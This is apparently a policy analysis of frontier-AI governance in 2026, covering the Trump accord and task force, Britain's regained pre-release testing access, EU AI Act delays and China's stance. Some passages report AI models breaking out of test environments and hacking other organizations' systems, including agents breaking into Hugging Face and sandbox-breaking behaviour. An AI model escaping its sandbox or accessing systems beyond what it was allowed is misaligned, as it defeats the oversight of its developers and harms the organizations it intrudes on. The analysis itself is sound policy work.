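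Foreign leaders joined in on September 21, when Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). In *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, Stanciuc (2026) counted signatories from 21 countries and the European Commission, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain, the Netherlands and Singapore. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were absent.

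The signatories wanted companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, test every frontier model before release, and give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge its risks. They asked governments to agree on common standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to consider a new institution that could set standards, help verify compliance and bring governments together when AI reached certain capabilities. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Støre compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The leaders left the details to later negotiation. They specified no technical thresholds and created no agency, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026).

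Trump answered the next day in his speech to the UN General Assembly. He called international oversight of AI a "globalist scheme" and said that the people who had warned about global warming "are now saying that AI is going to kill us all". Kratsios represented the administration at the September 23 Security Council session, organized by France, where the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic were due to speak.

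### The administration's reasons

The administration's main argument is about China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," Trump told reporters. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, similarly said that "the risk of not being first is high". Amodei wasn't asking the United States to stop alone, since his proposal includes negotiations with China. But the administration can reply that nobody yet has a reliable way to check whether China has slowed down, and the leaders who signed the September call more or less conceded this when they asked for an institution to help with verification. The argument is therefore strong against a slowdown that only Americans follow. It is much weaker against testing, because a review delays a developer by a month at most, and Trump accepted that delay in June.

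Scott Kupor, who helps run Trump's AI task force, argues that rules go out of date. He told Curi that the worst mistake would be to assume that knowledge about AI is static and regulate on that basis. The incidents of 2026 are a decent example. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems after reaching the internet from test environments. A law that only required tests before release would not have addressed these cases, because they happened during testing.

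The June order suggests a way around the problem. Trump let agencies set the test and the threshold, and they can revise both without a new law. Congress could make such a test compulsory and still let the agencies decide what it covers.

The administration also presents itself as answerable to Americans rather than to foreign officials. Kupor says the government's obligation is to show the American people that AI is good for them and to take their anxieties seriously. That is a reasonable objection to an international body with power over American companies, but the September signatories had only asked UN members, including the United States, to explore what such a body could do. The White House also weakens its claim to answer to Americans by keeping its testing framework secret, since voters can't judge a framework they haven't seen.

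### The accord and its deadlines

A week after the UN speech, on September 29, Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's new term for AI, which he ordered federal agencies to adopt on the same day). The six were Amodei, Huang, Musk for xAI, Zuckerberg for Meta, Sundar Pichai for Google and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The text fits on one page, with a second for signatures. It opens with the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), which quotes most of it. The companies agreed to four layers of "controls and audits":

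1. Internal controls to monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment. These cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to assess whether the controls work.
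4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from everyone involved and see that the company fixes the problems they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They accepted that in time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and said they were committed to the steps regardless.

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the accord has no enforcement mechanism. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it also doesn't provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method. Under the four layers, the auditor reports to the company's own board and has no duty to tell the government or the public. The layers also don't include any condition for stopping, which even the Seoul promises of 2024 did. The 2026 text is vaguer about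 limits than the Seoul promises, though it is more definite about who does the checking.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" but told reporters that it was very hard for somebody to come in and get into such complex models, even though the agreement depends on outside auditors doing so. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" thanks to Trump. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks.

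Kupor and other officials think the audits have more force than they appear to, because of securities law. If an auditor tells a board that its safety controls are failing and the company assures investors that they work, the company could face a serious lawsuit, even without a new AI law. But securities law protects investors, who may not mind a danger that falls mostly on other people. The legal threat is also likely to be weakest for companies that haven't sold shares to the public. OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, had just postponed its listing.

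Several other executives attended the meeting but didn't sign, including Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force headed by Clayton. It has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter also proposes looking at whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get around safeguards. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, objected that the effort lacked a durable strategy authorized by Congress. El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence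 Force'?* notes that nothing the White House released in October gave the task force a role in enforcing the accord.

However, members of the task force followed it up on December 3, when they met the six companies and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is a softer promise than the others.

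### What the critics got

The table compares the main requests from September with the administration's words and its conduct up to December 5, 2026.

| Request | Stated position | Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down frontier development | Refused, as a "hoax" | No slowdown policy; companies may slow themselves |
| Mandatory testing before release | Refused | Voluntary reviews, which have covered models from three developers |
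| Independent evaluation with enough access | Accepted, through the accord | Six companies due to hire auditors by December 31; no rule on access |
| Common standards among governments | Rejected as global governance | Companies to set standards among themselves |
| Reports of serious incidents | Under study | Task force considering a duty to notify the US government |
| An international institution | Refused, as a "globalist scheme" | None |

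The request for independent evaluation came closest to being met, but practice changed less than words did, because METR had already assessed AI agents inside four of the six companies. The accord adds a regular auditor who answers to the board, and it brings in xAI and Nvidia. As of December 5, none of the deadlines had passed, so these were still promises.

Testing before release is a partial concession. The government sees leading models early, which is much of what the foreign leaders wanted, but developers can legally decline and the terms aren't public. The administration neither endorsed nor acted on the proposals for a slowdown and an international institution. It did discuss a channel for AI concerns with China on September 20, but at the end of the month Trump said he didn't want to work with Xi Jinping on governing the technology, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence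 Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026).

### Why the position moved

The foreign leaders asked for outside evaluation on September 21, and Trump signed an accord promising it eight days later. The timing alone doesn't show that the request led to the promise. Trump's meeting with AI executives, at least, can't have been a response to the foreign leaders, because Garekar had reported on September 15 that he planned to summon the executives in the coming days. Trump had also announced plans for a task force before he signed the accord. Amodei, who attended the September 29 meeting, had already asked for outside evaluators on September 12.

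Støre said that he and Stubb had acted because people at AI companies were voicing concern. If so, the leaders' call and the accord had the same cause, just as the companies in the invented Tarn case had the same insurer. Both would have happened at about the same time even if nobody in the White House had read anything from either leader.

The reasons officials gave don't support the foreign leaders' claim. Trump praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" and Sacks praised Trump. But Trump had just denounced a globalist scheme and was very unlikely to thank the people he thought were behind it, so I wouldn't put much weight on officials not crediting the foreign leaders.

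Security incidents are a better explanation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the accord's clause about hacking "in unintended ways" with disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and it is hard to see why anyone would have written that clause without them. The June order was also mainly about hacking. But the incidents don't explain the date well. The accord came more than two months after the Hugging Face break-in in July, but only 17 days after Amodei's essay. I suspect the incidents made the subject unavoidable and the public split among company leaders made Trump want a visible agreement.

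Industry has the best record of getting what it asked for. In May, companies that wanted a shorter review got most of the cut they asked for. In September, Amodei and his allies got outside audits but not the slowdown, the government standards or the negotiations with China. Stubb and Støre also failed to get their institution. The administration gave way when critics asked for something companies could do themselves, but refused when asked to bind anyone.

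Public opinion probably mattered too. Trump signed the accord five weeks before the midterm elections, and Garekar wrote that lawmakers were under growing pressure as voters soured on AI and data centers. But the White House agreed on deadlines a month after the November 3 election, when it could have let the accord fade. This is weak evidence that votes were not the only reason, since setting a date is easy.

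Divisions inside the administration help to explain how Trump could call the danger a hoax and sign a safety agreement about two weeks later. Curi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, had worked behind the scenes for some oversight, while Sacks and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, worried about slowing companies down. Voluntary reviews and self-appointed auditors look very much like a compromise between the two camps, though Kupor insists there is "no daylight" between the president and anyone else. Sacks had already helped to stop an order in May, so the split alone can't explain why the supporters of oversight did better in September. The most likely reasons are the summer's incidents and the companies' own warnings.

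The foreign leaders may have hardened Trump's position slightly. They didn't start the hostility, since he had been attacking American executives for more than a week before he spoke at the UN. But his phrase "globalist scheme" turned a dispute about risk into one about sovereignty, and will make it awkward for him to join an international institution. What he signed a week later, however, showed no sign of a harder position.

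Terman's theory predicts more attention to Canada, Germany and Australia, which are American allies. But they had little to withhold, and Britain, France and Japan hadn't signed. The European Commission and the national governments have more leverage over the companies, which want to sell in their markets and may have agreed to audits partly with those customers in mind. Drafts of the accord could settle this. If the clause on external auditors was in a version from before September 21, the foreign leaders did not influence it.

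## Can allied governments change each other's AI policy?

The foreign leaders who publicly called for controls on frontier AI in September 2026 probably changed little in Washington. Britain did not sign their call. During the same weeks, it privately made a much smaller request, to let its AI Security Institute keep testing American models before release. By mid-October the White House had reportedly agreed.

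### How Britain lost its early look at new models and got it back

The institute has never had a legal right to test AI models. Sandle reported for Reuters in August 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others let it examine their models before release under voluntary agreements. On September 1 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, the latest version of its hacking-capable model, without giving the institute access. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* reported that this had never happened with an Anthropic model before, and that British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies.

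The explanation came out on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems first, and gave a further reason, "Because they're American companies" (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic would not comment, but when it released Mythos 5.1 it had said it was working with the US government to extend access to foreign partners as quickly as possible.

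A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg the next day, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The British government publicly played it down and said the institute was still working closely with the US government and both companies. The timing was awkward for the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had met Trump in New York on September 22 and used the trip to propose that the institute take a leading role in AI safety worldwide.

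The official also told Politico that reviewing models first had been American policy "with every new frontier model". But the institute had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release around the start of September, so either American testers had already finished with Astra or the policy was newer than the official claimed. Other countries were affected too. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes a September letter in which the institute said Anthropic had made clear that no organization outside the United States had Mythos 5.1.

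On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed its decision after lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. In a speech at Imperial College London the next day, Narayan said the government had been working with Washington and the companies "to retain access", at the UN and at a gathering of AI developers that King Charles hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland. He credited the King's event with starting the conversations that led to the breakthrough, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

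At that point there was little evidence of a reversal. Neither Trump's representatives nor the two companies had replied to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The only new model Narayan named, Gemini 4 Argon, belongs to Google, which was not one of the companies in the reported request. Ministers had also never confirmed that the institute had lost access to anything beyond Mythos 5.1, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*.

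Most of this was resolved in November. The institute tested the model behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before release, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). OpenAI said the institute had also tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini* adds that the OpenAI models in these tests lacked the public versions' barriers against cyberattacks, so the testers saw what the models could do without them. The institute therefore had access to both companies' models again within two months of the request becoming public.

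Nobody has said whether American agencies still go first. If they do, Washington may have kept the sequence it wanted and dropped only the delay for Britain. Either way, Britain regained only what it had in August.

### What Britain could offer or withhold

Britain had very little to withhold. In November the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which lists ten gaps in British AI policy, including the lack of any statutory power over access to models. Most leading developers are American or Chinese and so outside British jurisdiction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in July that it was unclear whether Britain would have access to the most advanced AI, and on what terms.

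This position proved weak in June, when the US government blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 and the previous prime minister, Keir Starmer, lobbied for days without winning an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a source who told the Telegraph that there was "zero chance" of special treatment. Officials indicated that any relaxation of the ban would probably apply to every country.

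Britain's relationship with the United States changed little between June and October, but Britain made a different request. Starmer had wanted British customers to have models that Washington considered dangerous, while Narayan wanted a government laboratory to look for the dangers. American officials stood to learn from that work because their own institute has only about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). For example, the British institute built a simulated company network that it expected to challenge new models for months, and found that GPT-6.2 Astra broke through it in just over five hours.

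Washington was also building up its own testing. In May it had announced agreements to examine models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before their release, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Once American officials could see the models early, they had little to lose by letting an ally see them too.

Several other things could explain the reversal. Anthropic already wanted to extend access to foreign partners. The administration was also softening more generally. Trump had signed the White House accord on September 29, and his task force said on October 9 that developers must report security incidents. The request was also meant to be temporary, so the American review may have ended. The claim that lobbying worked comes mainly from the Telegraph's report and from Narayan, who had reason to take credit. Still, the reversal came less than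 three weeks after the request became public, and it concerned Britain specifically, which a general softening doesn't explain well. Lobbying probably sped up a decision that the companies wanted and that American officials had few reasons to oppose.

In a Bloomberg interview carried by NDTV Profit, Narayan said that a country that depends on foreign technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

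### Washington and the EU's postponed rules

The EU faced much louder pressure from Washington. Its AI Act, the first broad law on AI, puts the heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Suppliers must manage the risks, keep records and make sure people can oversee the system. These duties were due to begin in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as machinery. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment the European Commission proposed on November 19, 2025, moved the dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028.

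American officials had been objecting to European technology rules all that year. Vice President Vance attacked them at the Paris summit in February. In April the US mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing its draft code of practice for general-purpose models. In August the US and EU promised in a joint trade statement to address "unjustified digital trade barriers", and days later Trump threatened large tariffs on countries whose digital taxes and rules, he said, discriminated against American companies. On November 24 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick went to Brussels and linked lower steel and aluminium tariffs to changes in EU digital rules. The Commission had made its proposal five days earlier, so his visit could only have influenced the later negotiations between governments and the European Parliament.

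The most direct evidence of American influence is a Financial Times report from early November 2025, in which a senior EU official said Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. The Commission maintained publicly that its digital laws were not up for negotiation in trade talks. Both statements could be true, since officials can discuss a law with a trading partner without bargaining over it.

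Pressure from inside Europe was at least as strong and much more specific. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, argued in a 2024 report for the Commission that complicated and overlapping technology rules were holding back European companies. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked for a two-year pause in the AI Act. A Commission spokesman ruled out a pause the next day. In September Draghi called for a halt to the stage covering high-risk systems. Two months later the Commission proposed delaying that stage by up to 16 months.

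The Commission said it was postponing the duties because the system for complying with them wasn't ready. The technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were indeed late, and some member states hadn't yet named the authorities that would enforce the law. The standards were already behind schedule in the spring of 2025, before Trump's tariff threat. But the Commission already knew they were late in July, when it ruled out a pause, so the late standards may not fully explain the postponement.

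Civil society groups rejected this reasoning. In November 2025, 127 organizations signed an open letter calling the wider package, which also loosened privacy law, the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. Critics pointed out that employers, police forces and welfare offices were already using such systems, so a delay would leave the people affected without protections the EU had promised them. They also objected to a proposal to exempt companies from registering systems that they had themselves judged not to be high-risk. Their strongest argument against the delay is that the industry experts who help write the standards have less reason to hurry if late standards postpone the law.

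The amendment's contents are better evidence about its causes than its timing is. Washington's April letter was about general-purpose models, which come mostly from American companies. The duties on those models began on schedule in August 2025, and the Omnibus left them in place. It postponed the high-risk duties, which apply to many European manufacturers, banks and software firms. During the negotiations the EU also added a ban on apps that create fake nude images, after the scandal over sexualized pictures made by Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The EU would probably have made different changes if it had been trying to placate Washington.

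The Commission was also postponing rules in other areas. In early 2025 it had proposed delaying its requirements for corporate sustainability reporting, citing the same worries about competitiveness. This suggests that the Commission would probably have delayed the high-risk duties even without American pressure, although the comparison is imperfect because the Trump administration disliked some of the sustainability rules too. American threats may have made governments that feared a trade war more willing to accept the delay. Records of the Commission's meetings with American officials would show whether anyone discussed the high-risk dates.

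### Britain's new name and missing bill

Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on February 14, 2025, three days after Vance spoke in Paris. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the change at the Munich Security Conference, where Vance criticized European governments over free speech the same day. Kyle called it "the logical next step" and said the institute's work "won't change". But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. When the government launched the institute in 2023, it said the institute would examine risks ranging from bias and misinformation to a complete loss of control over AI.

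Kyle may have dropped bias to please the Trump administration, which associated the subject with "woke" AI, but no published document or leak shows that American officials asked him to. Britain can't have been copying the American name, since the US government renamed its own AI Safety Institute almost four months later, in June 2025. If Washington influenced the British name, it was because British ministers guessed what American officials would like.

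Ministers also had their own reason to rename the institute. Britain had just refused to sign the Paris declaration, partly because it thought the text avoided hard questions of national security, and an institute focused on security was consistent with that complaint. Ten days after the renaming, a minister told Parliament that American companies had "led the way in taking security risks seriously" but that Britain still had to examine every model, wherever it came from, according to Parallel Parliament (2025), a website that republishes parliamentary records.

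The institute changed its name, but its practice on the most dangerous models changed much less. In November 2026 it warned Burnham that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, the kind of worry the word "safety" used to cover. If the renaming was a concession to anyone, the real concession seems to have been on bias research.

The link to Washington is better documented for Britain's delayed AI bill. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". In February 2025 the Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed the bill partly to align with the Trump administration and partly because they feared a law would make Britain less attractive to AI companies. In June it reported that ministers had delayed the bill again because they wanted a broader one that also covered copyright.

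Ministers never gave Washington as a reason for not introducing a bill. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, Feryal Clark, then a junior minister, answered that expert regulators should oversee most AI systems "at the point of use", as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her answer did not address the manifesto's promise of rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), which called for a ban on developing superintelligence, blamed the lack of a bill on "competing priorities".

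Fear of annoying Trump may explain some of Britain's delay in legislating on AI in 2025, but by autumn 2026 the government was willing to contradict him in public. Burnham was calling for global standards that Trump had rejected. Narayan was promising to go further than Washington where public safety required it, according to LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns*. In the speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan (2026) said "We will legislate wherever necessary". Yet the Commons committee found in November that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. A government that openly disagreed with Trump could have published a bill. Disagreement about copyright, and doubt about what a British law could achieve against American companies, are better explanations for the delay in 2026.

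Britain has also refused American demands to change policies that had stronger support at home. The National (2026) reported in April that Trump had frozen talks on a technology deal, which had come with £31 billion in promised American investment, because he was unhappy about Britain's tax on digital services and its refusal to relax food safety rules. Farmers and the Treasury had obvious reasons to support those policies. A bill that had never been published had no comparable group behind it, so ministers could postpone it with little political risk.

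### Friendship, dependence and shared interest

Terman's theory that governments listen more to friends than to rivals seems to fit the testing dispute only in part. Britain raised the matter privately and got what it wanted, and China could not have made the same request. But the theory relies partly on a friend having something to withdraw if it is ignored, and Britain had almost nothing.

Other allies also had very different results. According to Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense*, Anthropic refused to give EU regulators access to its first Mythos model, while three Japanese banks reportedly got it after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The EU, Japan and Britain are all American partners, so partnership can't explain the difference. It might be explained by what each intended to do with the model. The banks wanted to defend their own systems,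 whereas the EU has a law it can enforce against the developer.

Shared interest best explains the testing dispute, and lobbying is the likely reason for its speed. Shared interest also explains most of the EU's delay, because Washington and much of European industry disliked the same law, and the EU moved on the points where European companies wanted it to. Under the theory, governments criticize their friends mildly, so the American campaign in Brussels, which included tariff threats, is a poor test of it.

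Dependence is the best explanation for whatever influence Washington had on the British bill. Its effects are hard to study because they may occur without any criticism. A minister who expects Washington to object can drop a proposal before anyone outside the government sees it, and a count of demands and responses like Terman and Voeten's would not include it.

Britain is now trying to depend less on goodwill. Burnham has offered the institute's expertise to other countries and to the companies, and wants the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027, to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI. Some members of Parliament would go further and give the institute a legal basis for its access to models. That would give Britain leverage, because a developer that refused could lose the right to sell there. It would also make the institute more like the EU regulators that Anthropic turned away. American companies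 and officials have been comfortable with British testers partly because they can't punish anyone for what they find.

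## How does China respond to foreign pressure on AI safety?

Britain regained early access to American models because it asked a partner for something both sides wanted, but China is a rival of the United States, and many of the foreign measures it faces on AI restrict its access to technology. Even so, Chinese officials have picked up some of the language foreign scientists use about AI risk, supported a counterpart to Western AI safety institutes, and agreed to set up a channel with Washington for reporting AI incidents. There is much less evidence that foreigners have changed what Beijing requires of its own frontier developers.

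### What Chinese officials say, and to whom

China launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a few weeks before it signed the Bletchley declaration. That year its UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, told the Security Council that people must keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments", according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). MIRI, an American research institute that wants to halt the most advanced AI development, deliberately collected encouraging statements, so its memo isn't a balanced sample.

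Chinese leaders later became more specific. In July 2024 the Communist Party set a goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system", though the official explanation mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms rather than catastrophe. In April 2025 the Politburo, the party's senior leadership body, held a study session on AI. The official summary referred to "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of monitoring, risk warning and emergency response (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*).

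Xi (2026) told the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 17 that AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country", according to the full text published by Xinhua. News reports paraphrased this as a demand that no country dominate AI.

Xi's most concrete promises in the speech were to developing countries, and were mostly about access to AI. Over five years, China will offer them 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars, develop AI centres with six groups of countries, including the African Union and the Arab League, and help 30 countries use a Chinese weather-warning system. The day before the speech, 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan and Indonesia, signed an agreement to create a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026).

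Xi Jinping both criticized the United States and invited it to cooperate. He asked countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a reference to the American-led restrictions on technology exports to China. At the White House in September, he told Trump that the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other", according to *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

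At home, officials put more weight on growth. Xi praised an AI industry worth at least a trillion yuan and compared AI to a fine horse that should gallop with both speed and stability. But the Chinese public also hears about the dangers. Two days after Xi left Washington, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that managing AI well means dealing with misuse and loss of control, and that the United States shares the responsibility, according to The Business Times' *China media says US shares responsibility for managing AI*.

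### Scientists' statements and official texts

Chinese and foreign researchers have met five times since October 2023 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Two of the four founders, the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin, work at Tsinghua University in Beijing. The others are Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

At the first meeting, in Oxford, the participants called for coordinated global action to prevent uncontrolled development of frontier AI. In Beijing in March 2024 they proposed red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help, according to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*. They presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials, who responded with enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*, an account on the website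 of the research group FAR.AI.

IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, issued in Venice that September, asked developers to demonstrate to their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. It also suggested that countries could make access to their markets depend on compliance with global standards. At the fifth IDAIS meeting, in London in 2026, participants warned that within a year people with minimal technical skill would be able to carry out some cyberattacks that only states can carry out now, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

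The clearest result of such contacts is the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), a network of existing Chinese institutions. Drawing on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language sources, Singer and colleagues trace it to the Bletchley summit, where Britain and the United States announced their own safety institutes. At a Beijing conference in June 2024, several Chinese panelists responded warmly when the American-based physicist Max Tegmark raised the idea of a Chinese institute. Several groups then competed for the role, and CnAISDA launched alongside the Paris summit in February 2025.

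The order of events and the borrowed model both suggest that foreigners influenced the decision. But some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks since the late 2010s, so the foreign institutes mostly gave them a way to win official support for views they already held. The resulting body, CnAISDA, was modest. In June 2025 it had no visible staff or budget of its own, tested no models, and had a website only in English. Its Chinese name, unlike its English one, puts development before safety.

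The table shows where four ideas appeared early on and which later Chinese texts contain them.

| Idea | Early appearance | Later Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| AI under human control | Science ministry's ethical norms, 2021 | Xi's 2026 speech and his talks with Trump |
| Risk warning and response | Zhang Jun at the Security Council, 2023 | Politburo summary, 2025; Xi's 2026 speech |
| Red lines | IDAIS statement in Beijing, 2024 | Paper that CnAISDA presented at its launch, 2025 |
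| Catastrophic or existential risk | Scientists' statement on extinction and the Bletchley declaration, 2023 | The same CnAISDA paper |

Xi's main safety phrase, human control, can't have come from the dialogues, because the science ministry had published it two years before they began. Xue Lan, a Tsinghua professor who at one time chaired the ministry's advisory body, later signed two of the IDAIS statements, so China may have influenced the foreign scientists as well. The more alarming vocabulary did appear in a Chinese text, but members of the scientists' own circle presented it. Xi's four proposals in Shanghai mention neither red lines nor existential risk.

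Xi may still have moved towards the scientists. Contributors to DigiChina's *Forum* identify a Shanghai speech as his first known mention of the risk of losing control of AI in particular. But they doubt that Chinese leaders are worried about what foreign researchers call alignment, meaning whether a system's goals match what its makers intended. An essay in the party's main theory journal the day before the speech defined human control more broadly, to include preserving people's judgment and power.

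If foreign ideas reach China's leaders, they probably do so through Chinese scientists. Zheng Nanning, who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, warned three months later that AI could escape control by repeatedly improving itself, according to *Special Edition*, an aisafetychina newsletter about AI safety in China. Zheng may have reached that view without foreign influence.

### Two agreements with Washington

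The best example of China accepting an American request on AI is the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. In May 2024 a State Department official had publicly urged China and Russia to match American, British and French declarations on the subject.

The request was also easy to accept because neither government had said it wanted AI to make that decision, neither can inspect the other's systems, and the promise applied to both. Two months earlier, China had declined to endorse a broader set of principles on military AI at a summit in Seoul.

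After Trump and Xi met at the White House on September 24, 2026, their governments announced a regular dialogue on AI, with a round due by November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) confirmed both on the Chinese side. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) reported a White House announcement that the leaders had also agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua continued to write "artificial intelligence", and Global Times' *China respects US choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026) reported that a Chinese spokesperson said only that China respected the American choice of term. Beijing often seems to handle small disagreements this way, neither adopting nor attacking the American position.

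The AI safety channel that Trump and Xi agreed to set up doesn't look like a Chinese concession, because Xi had asked for more cooperation than Trump would accept. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump told reporters he "would rather not integrate" because the United States was ahead, and that the country would not be "putting on brakes".

Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that for the channel to work, each government must first make its own AI companies report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on which ones to pass on. Triolo thought a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites or other systems in either country. The American task force had announced a reporting duty for developers in October, so a working channel would require a comparable system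 in China.

On November 10 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Three days later, VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that Bessent had not said whether the channel was working. When the presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Xi repeated that AI must remain under human control. In its account of the meeting, China promised more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough.

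### Chip controls and bans on Chinese models

Three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Xi still gave Trump a rare welcome at the airport. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero suggests that Beijing was trying to protect its relationship with the president because other parts of the administration were behind the new controls.

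US export controls are a poor test of how China responds to criticism of its safety record. Washington uses them to keep its lead in AI, so Beijing couldn't get them lifted by testing Chinese models more carefully. The controls may also have made China less willing to depend on foreigners, as Fortune (2026) reports that they have spurred it to develop its own technology.

In early 2025, just after DeepSeek's R1 model showed how close Chinese developers were to American ones, Italy's data protection authority blocked the company's chatbot and Australia banned it from government devices. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposed overstretching the concept of national security. Xi made the same complaint in Shanghai a year later.

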